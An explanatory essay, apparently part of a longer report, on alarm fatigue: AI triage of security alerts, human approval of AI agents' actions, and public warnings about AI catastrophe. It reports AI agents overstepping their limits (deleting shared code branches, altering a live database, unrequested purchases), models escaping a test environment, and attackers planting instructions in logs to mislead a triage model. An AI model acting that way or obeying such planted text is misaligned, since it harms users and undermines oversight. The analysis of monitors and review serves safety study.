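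A test of whether an AI system matches those employees has to report separately how many attacks the system catches and how many harmless alerts it passes on. A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because someone at the supercomputing center who dismissed every alert unread would have been right about nearly all of them but missed every attack. If the system passed on 1 percent of the harmless alerts there, the nine analysts would have about 138 a day to examine, or 15 each. At 17 percent, they would have more than 2,300.

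The more serious error is closing an alert about a real attack, because nobody may look at it again. With only three attacks setting off alerts in 19 months of monitoring, a SOC would need years to learn how often this happens. It can find out sooner by hiring people to stage realistic attacks and checking which alerts the system closes. Some of these tests should target the AI itself, because attackers control some of the text in logs, such as the web addresses they request, and can hide instructions there telling the model that everything is fine.

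### When the reports are true

Better triage can remove false alerts, but people can also get too many true ones. In 2026, AI systems became very good at finding security flaws in software, and the people who fix those flaws struggled to keep up. In November, the technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the year's total had already passed 100,000. VulnCheck, a security firm, attributed most of the increase to AI. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any previous full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) by Krebs on Security.

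Other software makers fix flaws much more slowly. Anthropic, an AI company, keeps a public list of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4 percent were fixed. Some of the reports may have been too recent for a fix, but a maintainer who receives 100 reports a month and can fix 50 flaws a month will be 600 behind after a year, even if every report is correct.

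Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, so it makes sense for maintainers to fix those first if they can predict which they will be. But that percentage has stayed about the same while the total has more than doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has probably more than doubled too, and maintainers can't ignore the increase. AI can write the fixes, which would save maintainers the slowest part of the work, but a bad fix can break the software or introduce a new flaw, so someone still has to decide whether to accept each one.

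## Asking people to approve the actions of AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, running commands or sending email. Many ask the user to approve an action before they take it. Like an alarm, this prompt signals that something may need a response, though usually nothing does. The user's job is to refuse the rare action that would do harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of such actions from the company's incident log, including an agent that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction and one that tried to change a live database.

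### What the approval rate shows

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent presented for approval. Anthropic took the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through without reading.

A high approval rate can't show that users approve an AI agent's actions without reading the prompts, though they may well do so. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who read every prompt and judged every command correctly would still approve 99.9 percent of the commands.

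The difference in refusal rates between commands and plans is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one plan covers many commands. If a task involves 16 prompts and a user has a 3 percent chance of refusing each one independently, the chance of at least one refusal is 39 percent (1 − 0.97¹⁶), the same as for plans. People also reject plans for ordinary reasons, such as wanting a different design.

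Users' attempts to avoid approval prompts are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Incident reports can't measure how often such failures happen, but these show that a prompt can fail even when someone reads it.

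### The planted command

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. Anthropic's automated check, a language model that reviews actions before they run, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

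The published totals show how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both the check and human approval would have stopped 89.6 percent of the commands, barely more than the check alone, so a person who clicks through prompts adds almost no protection.

Testers refused about 17 percent of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like alarm fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who click quickly may also see more prompts in a session, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the command would appear.

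Even if repetition caused the whole drop, it explains only a small part of the failure. If everyone had done as well as the early testers, they would still have approved 83 percent of the dangerous commands. Many may not have understood what the command would do. Others may not have cared, because they were in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Some may already have had a habit of approving prompts in other software. A rest break wouldn't fix any of these problems, though the study can't separate their effects.

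Anthropic was also justifying a product change, since it was about to replace most prompts with the automated check. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in this study, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. In an earlier test, described in Anthropic's March post, the check blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, but it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic wrote then that the check was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

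### When people do refuse

People refused the agent's actions far more often in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

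One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a language model had picked, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| Design | Average prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when shown | All overreaching actions blocked |
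|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| Model picks what to ask about | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| User-written rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

People shown ordinary prompts refused 60 percent of the overreaching actions, whereas people in Anthropic's study refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. The first group read plain descriptions instead of code, saw only 18 prompts, and had reason to refuse seven of them. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

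The 40 percent approval rate also partly reflects honest disagreement about what counts as overreach. Of the 34 people who saw every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action, the approval rate falls to 32 percent.

A simple cry-wolf effect doesn't explain the second group's results. The model raised the share of prompts worth refusing from 39 to 70 percent, yet people approved slightly more of the overreaching actions. With so few prompts, they may not have noticed that a larger share were worth refusing. They may also have judged each offer by whether it seemed useful, in which case better screening alone wouldn't make them refuse more.

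The rules failed mainly because people used most of them to postpone decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then usually approved the action when the prompt appeared. The strictest people chose "never" and so saw fewer prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the rest but can't explain why the group blocked fewer overreaching actions in total. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, but the original randomized sample gave a similar result.

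### What practitioners say, and what reviewers do

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 reached the questions about permissions. About 48 percent of the 107 said they read permission requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. Anthropic's testers, though a different group of people, give reason to doubt the 48 percent figure.

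A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another described approving requests in a rush to deliver work. These accounts sound as much like overload as habituation.

But 77 percent said they look more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain greater privileges. If they do, much of their clicking is a sensible way to save attention, like a nurse leaving a low-priority alarm for later. It also means software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. Salerno and colleagues warn that the clicks may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

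*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 28 to 42 percent and the number of comments per review fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient towards all code.

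Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation, but they couldn't measure code quality. The agents received updates during those months, and better code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments. Even in their last reviews, the reviewers gave approval less than half the time, far below the 97 percent approval rate for prompts.

### Fewer prompts that explain more

The review used at process plants suggests that an agent should ask for approval only when the user could know something that would make them refuse. Reading a file in the project folder or making an edit that the user can easily undo rarely needs a decision. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, removes the need for many other prompts. However, someone has to configure it for each new task and open it up when the agent needs the internet.

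The remaining prompts can state what an action would do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that most prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line, which tells the user very little. For example, a command that runs a script looks routine, but its effect depends on what is in the script.

Sometimes even a clear description of the next action isn't enough for a user to spot a problem. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the user can recognize the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

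Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four prompts on cases like this. Eighty volunteers, 20 per prompt, each judged six harmless and six unsafe requests:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
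| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect seemed to help further, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The better prompts also take longer to read. At 100 prompts a day, the last design would take 55 minutes, compared with 27 for the short description, so it makes sense only if there are few prompts. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, a rate that real users would almost never see. People might stop reading even a good prompt after 1,000 harmless ones.

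Approving a whole plan replaces many small decisions with one, made while the user is still thinking about the goal. But a plan to "clean up old files" doesn't specify which files the agent will delete, and the agent may change course later. Plan approval therefore works best with another check before any step that is irreversible or wasn't in the plan. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end.

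### Letting software screen the actions

An automated check can screen every risky command without fatigue. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of which are dangerous. At the error rates in Anthropic's March test, the check would flag about eight of the dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones. If the user were asked to approve only these 48, about one prompt in six would be for a dangerous action, compared with one in 1,000 if the user had to approve every action.

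That greatly improves predictive value, but people still have to refuse the dangerous actions. If they approved 46 percent of them, as Yan's second group did with overreaching actions, they would stop only four or five of the ten, whereas blocking all the flagged actions would stop eight.

When Claude Code's check blocks an action, it tells the agent to look for a safer way, so a mistaken block usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user takes over.

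Anthropic compared sessions from real use that its safety software had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the check. This is encouraging, but it doesn't give the rate of harm across all sessions. If the software flagged sessions with the check three times as often as sessions with manual approval, the sessions with the check would have had slightly more harm per session overall. Users also chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have had different tasks.

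People can still help when the software lacks information. Hossain and colleagues suggest that when a check can't determine whether an action is allowed, it should send the case to a person and show what evidence is missing. That person then has a specific question to answer.

### What users no longer see

Claude Code now starts in automatic mode by default in its main programming interfaces, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users in this mode avoid hundreds of prompts but also miss information that the prompts used to show them.

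Most importantly, the user loses the chance to correct a misunderstanding. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. Asking the user would have been the best way to find out.

Users also stop seeing most blocked actions. If an agent tries to delete a database and is blocked, it does no damage, but its owner would probably want to know about the attempt before giving it more access. Without the routine prompts, users also know less about what the agent has been doing, which makes it harder for them to take over when the check stops the agent.

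In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58 percent of respondents wanted a lasting record of agents' activity. But 42 percent sometimes reduced or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or had too much information, so a complete log isn't enough. A short report at the end of each session could list what the check blocked, which of its actions the agent can't undo, and what it changed outside the project. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the actions themselves.

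### Testing whether reviewers are paying attention

An organization that relies on human approval can plant dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, and count how many people refuse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call these planted errors canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that managers could use to judge performance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without reviewing any better.

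Results for a whole team are more reliable than results for one person. If 100 people each get one planted request in a month and 20 refuse it, the team's true refusal rate is probably between 12 and 28 percent. A single reviewer who refuses six of 12 planted requests in a year could have a true rate from about 21 to 79 percent. The tests are therefore better for comparing prompt designs than for ranking employees. Randomly assigning tests to early or late in a session would also show how much attention declines with repetition.

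Planted dangerous requests will usually outnumber real ones. If one prompt in 200 is a test and one in 10,000 is a real danger, about 50 of every 51 dangerous requests will be tests. Planted requests are less likely than planted hospital alarms to teach people to ignore real dangers, because a reviewer who suspects a test must still refuse the request to pass. But if all the tests look alike, reviewers may learn to spot them and approve everything else, so the organization should vary the tests and base some on its own past incidents.

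## Warning about AI hazards

Since 2023, researchers and executives have repeatedly warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. Critics accuse them of crying wolf, which implies that earlier warnings were false and that people have begun to ignore new ones. Someone deciding whether to issue a warning about AI needs to know whether either claim is true.

### What the critics say

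At a New York Times conference in late 2024, the technology columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount their predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist in the same discussion, compared the fear of AI to earlier fears about trains and electricity.

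The argument intensified in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, then put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. The chief executives of both companies also warned of serious risks that month, according to ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026).

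*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) calls such warnings "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that advertises how powerful a product is. Jones complains that Coxon gave no evidence and that journalists repeat round numbers like 10 percent without asking where they come from. Jones also suspects that companies are preparing to sell shares or seeking regulations that would burden their rivals. But Jones, who was writing for a campaign group that opposes the AI industry, considers rogue AI a serious risk and objects that hyperbole makes it harder to judge.

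Hendershott (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried AI*, blames distrust of AI warnings on other people's earlier warnings. After decades of alarm about climate change, the pandemic and cryptocurrency, Hendershott writes, "even sincere warnings sound false", although the people worried about AI may be right. If many listeners feel this way, AI researchers are losing credibility because of false alarms that they didn't raise.

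Others doubt the expertise of the people giving the warnings. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, writes that Coxon, who had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, could report what people there were thinking, but that some of Coxon's other claims were speculative. Insiders can describe a company's worries accurately and still be poor at predicting whether they will come true.

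Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that nobody had given a compelling account of how AI could cause extinction. Das doubts that AI systems could improve themselves beyond human control, partly because computing power and good data are scarce. These doubts don't depend on earlier warnings having failed, so a better record of predictions wouldn't answer them. Persuading Das would take a better argument or new evidence.

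### Were the earlier warnings false?

Around the start of 2025, one writer who shares the concern about AI looked for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had already proved wrong. The writer found none in several published accusations of failed warnings or in the replies to a request on Twitter.

A protest group reportedly claimed that every AI model trained with more than 10²³ calculations risked causing extinction, which would have included models already in use. A policy organization proposed strict rules for models starting at the same threshold. People also often cite OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay releasing GPT-2 as another example, but the company was worried about misinformation and other misuse, not extinction.

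The search was far from thorough. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of the writer's followers already agreed with the writer. Requiring a specific prediction also excludes the vague warnings that critics find most annoying, such as the claim that AI will destroy humanity one day, which can never be proven wrong because it gives no date.

The critics' examples are also weak. The specific failures that Jones lists, such as Bill Gates's claim in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years, are promises rather than false alarms. They are a reason to distrust technology executives' forecasts. Guo's comparison with trains is weak because, although Victorian doctors feared that the jolting could drive passengers insane, the writer found no one who had explained how trains could end the world. Physicists agreed in 2008 that a new particle collider was safe when some people feared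 it would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, but AI experts have not agreed that AI is safe.

A rule that developers must test every model above a certain size doesn't imply that the next one will be a disaster, just as a speed limit doesn't imply that the next driver will crash. Critics sometimes mistake such precautions for predictions. But if a rule stops 50 harmless models and no dangerous ones, developers will experience it as 50 false alarms, regardless of what the people who wrote it predicted.

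A warning can also look false because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Before 2000, programmers spent years fixing software that stored only the last two digits of the year. When January 1 passed without a disaster, many people decided that the danger had been imaginary. But people who give warnings can't claim credit for every disaster that doesn't happen. They need evidence of what would have gone wrong. In this case, someone could have gotten it by running unrepaired software with its clock set forward.

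### What uneventful years show

The fact that AI systems keep not ending the world is evidence about the warnings, but its strength depends on what the warner predicted. Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent in a decade comes to about 1 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly. Suppose a listener initially thinks it equally likely that a warner is right and that there is no danger at all. This is how four uneventful years should change the listener's mind:

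| Warner's estimate of the risk per year | Chance of four uneventful years if the warner is right | Listener's new confidence in the warner |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 49% |
| 10% | 66% | 40% |
| 50% | 6% | 6% |

Four years without a disaster should ruin the reputation of someone who put the yearly chance of one at 50 percent, but should hardly affect the reputation of someone who put it at 1 percent.

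Even these figures overstate what people can learn, because the hazard changes as AI systems improve. If only systems much more capable than today's are dangerous, the last four years would have been uneventful whether or not the warner is right. This is a fair defense, but a warner could use it to dismiss every uneventful year. To be believed, the warner should name something milder that ought to happen first if the danger is real, such as systems evading their developers' controls.

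Some of those milder events resemble the conditions that trigger ordinary alarms. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the internet, and investigators reported that about 700 AI agents then hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. People can count such incidents, investigate them and measure how long the response took. Extinction from AI has no past cases from which to calculate a base rate, whereas a weather agency can compare thousands of tornado warnings with what happened.

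### How many warnings are worthwhile

Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, argues that people should often warn of disasters that probably won't happen. The reasoning is the same as in the cost-loss rule for weather warnings: if a disaster is bad enough, preventing it is worth many false alarms. Grace also objects to the idea that people get only one chance to raise an alarm, because that idea encourages people who see a danger to keep quiet until the danger is undeniable.

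Grace is right that one uneventful outcome doesn't discredit a warning. But the argument shows only when a warning is worth answering, and that depends on how much each listener would lose by responding. Someone who has never used AI might lose little from a one-year pause in its development, while an investor in an AI company could lose a fortune.

There is a further difficulty when the possible loss is human extinction. The loss is so large that the rule seems to justify answering almost any warning, including one that somebody made up. But, as with the villagers' sheep, only the loss that a response would prevent counts. These figures assume a world population of 8 billion and count only people alive today:

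| Listener's estimate of the risk | Effect of the proposed action | Average number of lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Cuts the risk by a tenth | 80 million |
| 0.1% | Cuts the risk by a tenth | 800,000 |
| 10% | None, because other developers carry on | 0 |

People could support an effective action even if they think the risk is a hundredth of Hubinger's estimate, and they should reject a useless one even if they accept the estimate. A warning that gives a probability but proposes no action therefore leaves out much of what listeners need to decide.

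### How rival laboratories might react

AI companies compete, so each has reason to suspect the others' warnings. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, describes two laboratories that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory that receives a warning must consider whether its rival is exaggerating the risk to gain an advantage.

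In the model, both laboratories may require so much evidence of danger before acting that even a compelling warning doesn't lead them to act together, because each fears losing its place in the race. A laboratory that shares only its most frightening evidence can also destroy trust in shared evidence generally. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it, but the laboratory that is furthest ahead will probably see a new danger first, when its rivals are least able to check.

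Verification may not be enough, because a rival that believes a warning might speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and began helping defenders fix the flaws. But the announcement also revealed to competitors how capable the model was, and OpenAI's chief executive called it "fear-based marketing".

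In Ding's model, a laboratory's warning proves to a rival that a hazard exists and suggests that the laboratory has made progress. The rival then weighs the added risk of rushing against the benefit of catching up. Laboratories with the most valuable leads have the most to lose if a rival speeds up, so they report dangers less often.

Rewarding companies for warnings can backfire. Suppose a subsidy raises a laboratory's total benefit from issuing a warning by 40 percent. In the part of the model where a rival speeds up after some warnings but not others, the laboratory would issue 40 percent more warnings, and each would be 40 percent more likely to make the rival speed up. The rival would therefore speed up almost twice as often (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96).

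Ding finds that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to avoid an accident that would also hurt it. Such a laboratory wouldn't issue a warning if it expected rivals to speed up so much that the added risk outweighed the protection. Adding a confidential channel for some reports can also make rivals less likely to speed up after each public warning.

Both models show what could happen under their assumptions, not what laboratories do. Ding notes that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

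### Have people stopped listening?

Americans have become more concerned about AI since 2021, whereas their concern should have fallen if repeated warnings had caused a cry-wolf effect. The Pew Research Center has asked them since that year how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. Among adults under 30, it rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026.

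People can be concerned about AI in daily life because of jobs or privacy, so polls about extinction are more relevant. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans who were concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37 percent in March 2025 to 43 percent in June. Over a longer period, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a political split:

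| Concerned that AI could end humanity | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

The 37 percent in March 2025 is lower than either group's figure in 2023, so concern may have dipped. This possible dip is the best sign of a cry-wolf effect in these polls, but concern rose again within three months. Liberals and conservatives have lived through the same uneventful years, so the political split also suggests that people respond partly to who is warning them.

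In an early YouGov poll, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. If people lose their fear by seeing harmless AI systems, as the cry-wolf explanation holds, frequent users should have been the least worried. These groups surely differed in other ways, though, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

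YouGov's 2025 poll drew on a panel that anyone could join, which can bias the results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing five surveys that recruited people at random. More people were negative than positive about AI in all five. The wording still affected the results, because many people chose a middle answer when the survey offered one.

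Concern was high after the warnings of September 2026. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported another poll that month, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly. Without earlier answers to the same questions, these polls can't show how much the warnings changed people's minds. The share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives had barely changed since March.

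People who are concerned about AI also don't necessarily act on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll from before the September warnings in which 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only about 2 percent both thought so and ranked AI among their two most important issues. This could be fatigue, but voters may also have seen nothing they could do, or said "likely" without much thought. Fatigue would mean that they once cared more, which a single poll can't show.

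The reception of individual warnings doesn't show a steady decline either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares how often people viewed three researchers' resignation posts:

| Researcher | Company | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million |

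In September 2026, a warning similar to Sharma's reached about 100 times as many people. American senators from both parties took it seriously, even though the first two numbers could have looked like proof of alarm fatigue in February. President Trump, however, dismissed the apocalyptic warnings as part of a scam, according to Hendershott.

Lichtenberg suggests that public anger about data centers had prepared people to listen. Another possible explanation is an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true. The size of the audience shows that earlier warnings hadn't stopped people from paying attention to a new one, but it doesn't show that Coxon was right.

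Overall, the evidence suggests that the public has not generally stopped responding to warnings about AI. Officials or journalists may have grown tired of them, but these polls don't report on those groups separately. People do seem to distrust those giving the warnings. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 percent wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development. These results are a good reason to have someone outside the company check a warning.

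### How to issue a warning about AI

1. State what could happen, how likely it is, and by when. A range such as 5 to 20 percent is better than a precise number that nobody can justify.
2. Describe the evidence and label any guesswork. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends labeling conjectures and disclosing conflicts of interest even in early exploratory work.
3. Name an action, who should take it, and how much it would help. A process plant deletes alarms that require no action, and a concern about AI that requires none yet may be better published as research.
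4. Use a few warning levels whose meanings don't change from one company or month to the next.
5. Let outsiders check the evidence. If publishing it would help criminals, the company can show it to vetted reviewers. If even that is too dangerous for now, the company can record that the evidence exists and why it is secret, then release it when the risk has fallen.
6. Give the warning an expiry date. When that date arrives, withdraw the warning or renew it, and explain why.
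7. Publish a record of every prediction, including the wrong ones, with a score for each.

Other fields already use some of these practices. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has standard categories for nuclear incidents, so people don't have to negotiate what words mean during a crisis. International health rules set deadlines for reporting outbreaks. Mengesha proposes that AI companies, governments and others file plans in advance for particular scenarios. People who receive a warning would then already have a planned response.

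Four warning levels would probably be enough:

| Level | Meaning | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Someone expects a danger from future systems | Fund research and make emergency plans |
| Not ruled out | Tests couldn't show that a system lacks a dangerous ability | Restrict access and improve the tests |
| Detected | Testers observed the dangerous ability or behavior | Fix it before release and tell people at risk |
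| Happening | The system is causing harm outside tests | Stop the system and notify the authorities |

Separating "not ruled out" from "detected" is especially important. Suppose 10 of 100 AI models could help someone build a weapon. A test correctly clears 45 of the 90 harmless models and none of the dangerous ones. Testers can't rule out the danger for the other 55, but only 10 of them, or 18 percent, are dangerous. Restricting all 55 might be sensible. But if the announcement implies that all 55 can help build weapons, 45 of the warnings will later look like false alarms.

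A simple way to score a prediction is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 10 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, and no one would survive to score a correct prediction of extinction. The record therefore has to include many smaller predictions, such as whether a model will escape a test environment within a year. It should also compare forecasters on the same questions, because anyone can score well by predicting easy things.

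### Rewriting one warning from 2026

According to Lichtenberg, Hubinger warned that the chance of extinction within a decade was more than 10 percent and that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. The warning was more specific than many because it included a probability and a time frame. But "more than 10 percent" could mean 11 or 90, and Lichtenberg mentions no action for anyone to take.

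The warning is a forecast, since nobody has observed a system that could cause extinction. Two other Anthropic researchers supported Coxon's account, and one called it "broadly accurate". Their support suggests that others at the company share the concern, but it isn't an independent check because they have the same employer and much of the same information.

The claim about the missing plan is the easiest part to check. A version that followed the procedure might read like this, with an invented upper limit and deadlines:

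> As of September 2026, I estimate a 10 to 30 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction by September 2036. This is my judgment about future systems, not a test result. I work for Anthropic, which has a financial interest in how people see its technology. By March 2027, Anthropic should show independent reviewers its plan for controlling superintelligent systems, or state publicly that it has none. I will renew or withdraw this warning in September 2027.

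The extinction estimate is no more certain in this version, and Das could still reject it. But a skeptic who thinks the chance is 0.1 percent could agree that Anthropic should produce a plan, because writing one is a much smaller burden than a pause. By March 2027, everyone could see whether the company had done so. If reviewers found the plan sound, Hubinger would have to lower the estimate or explain why it hadn't changed.
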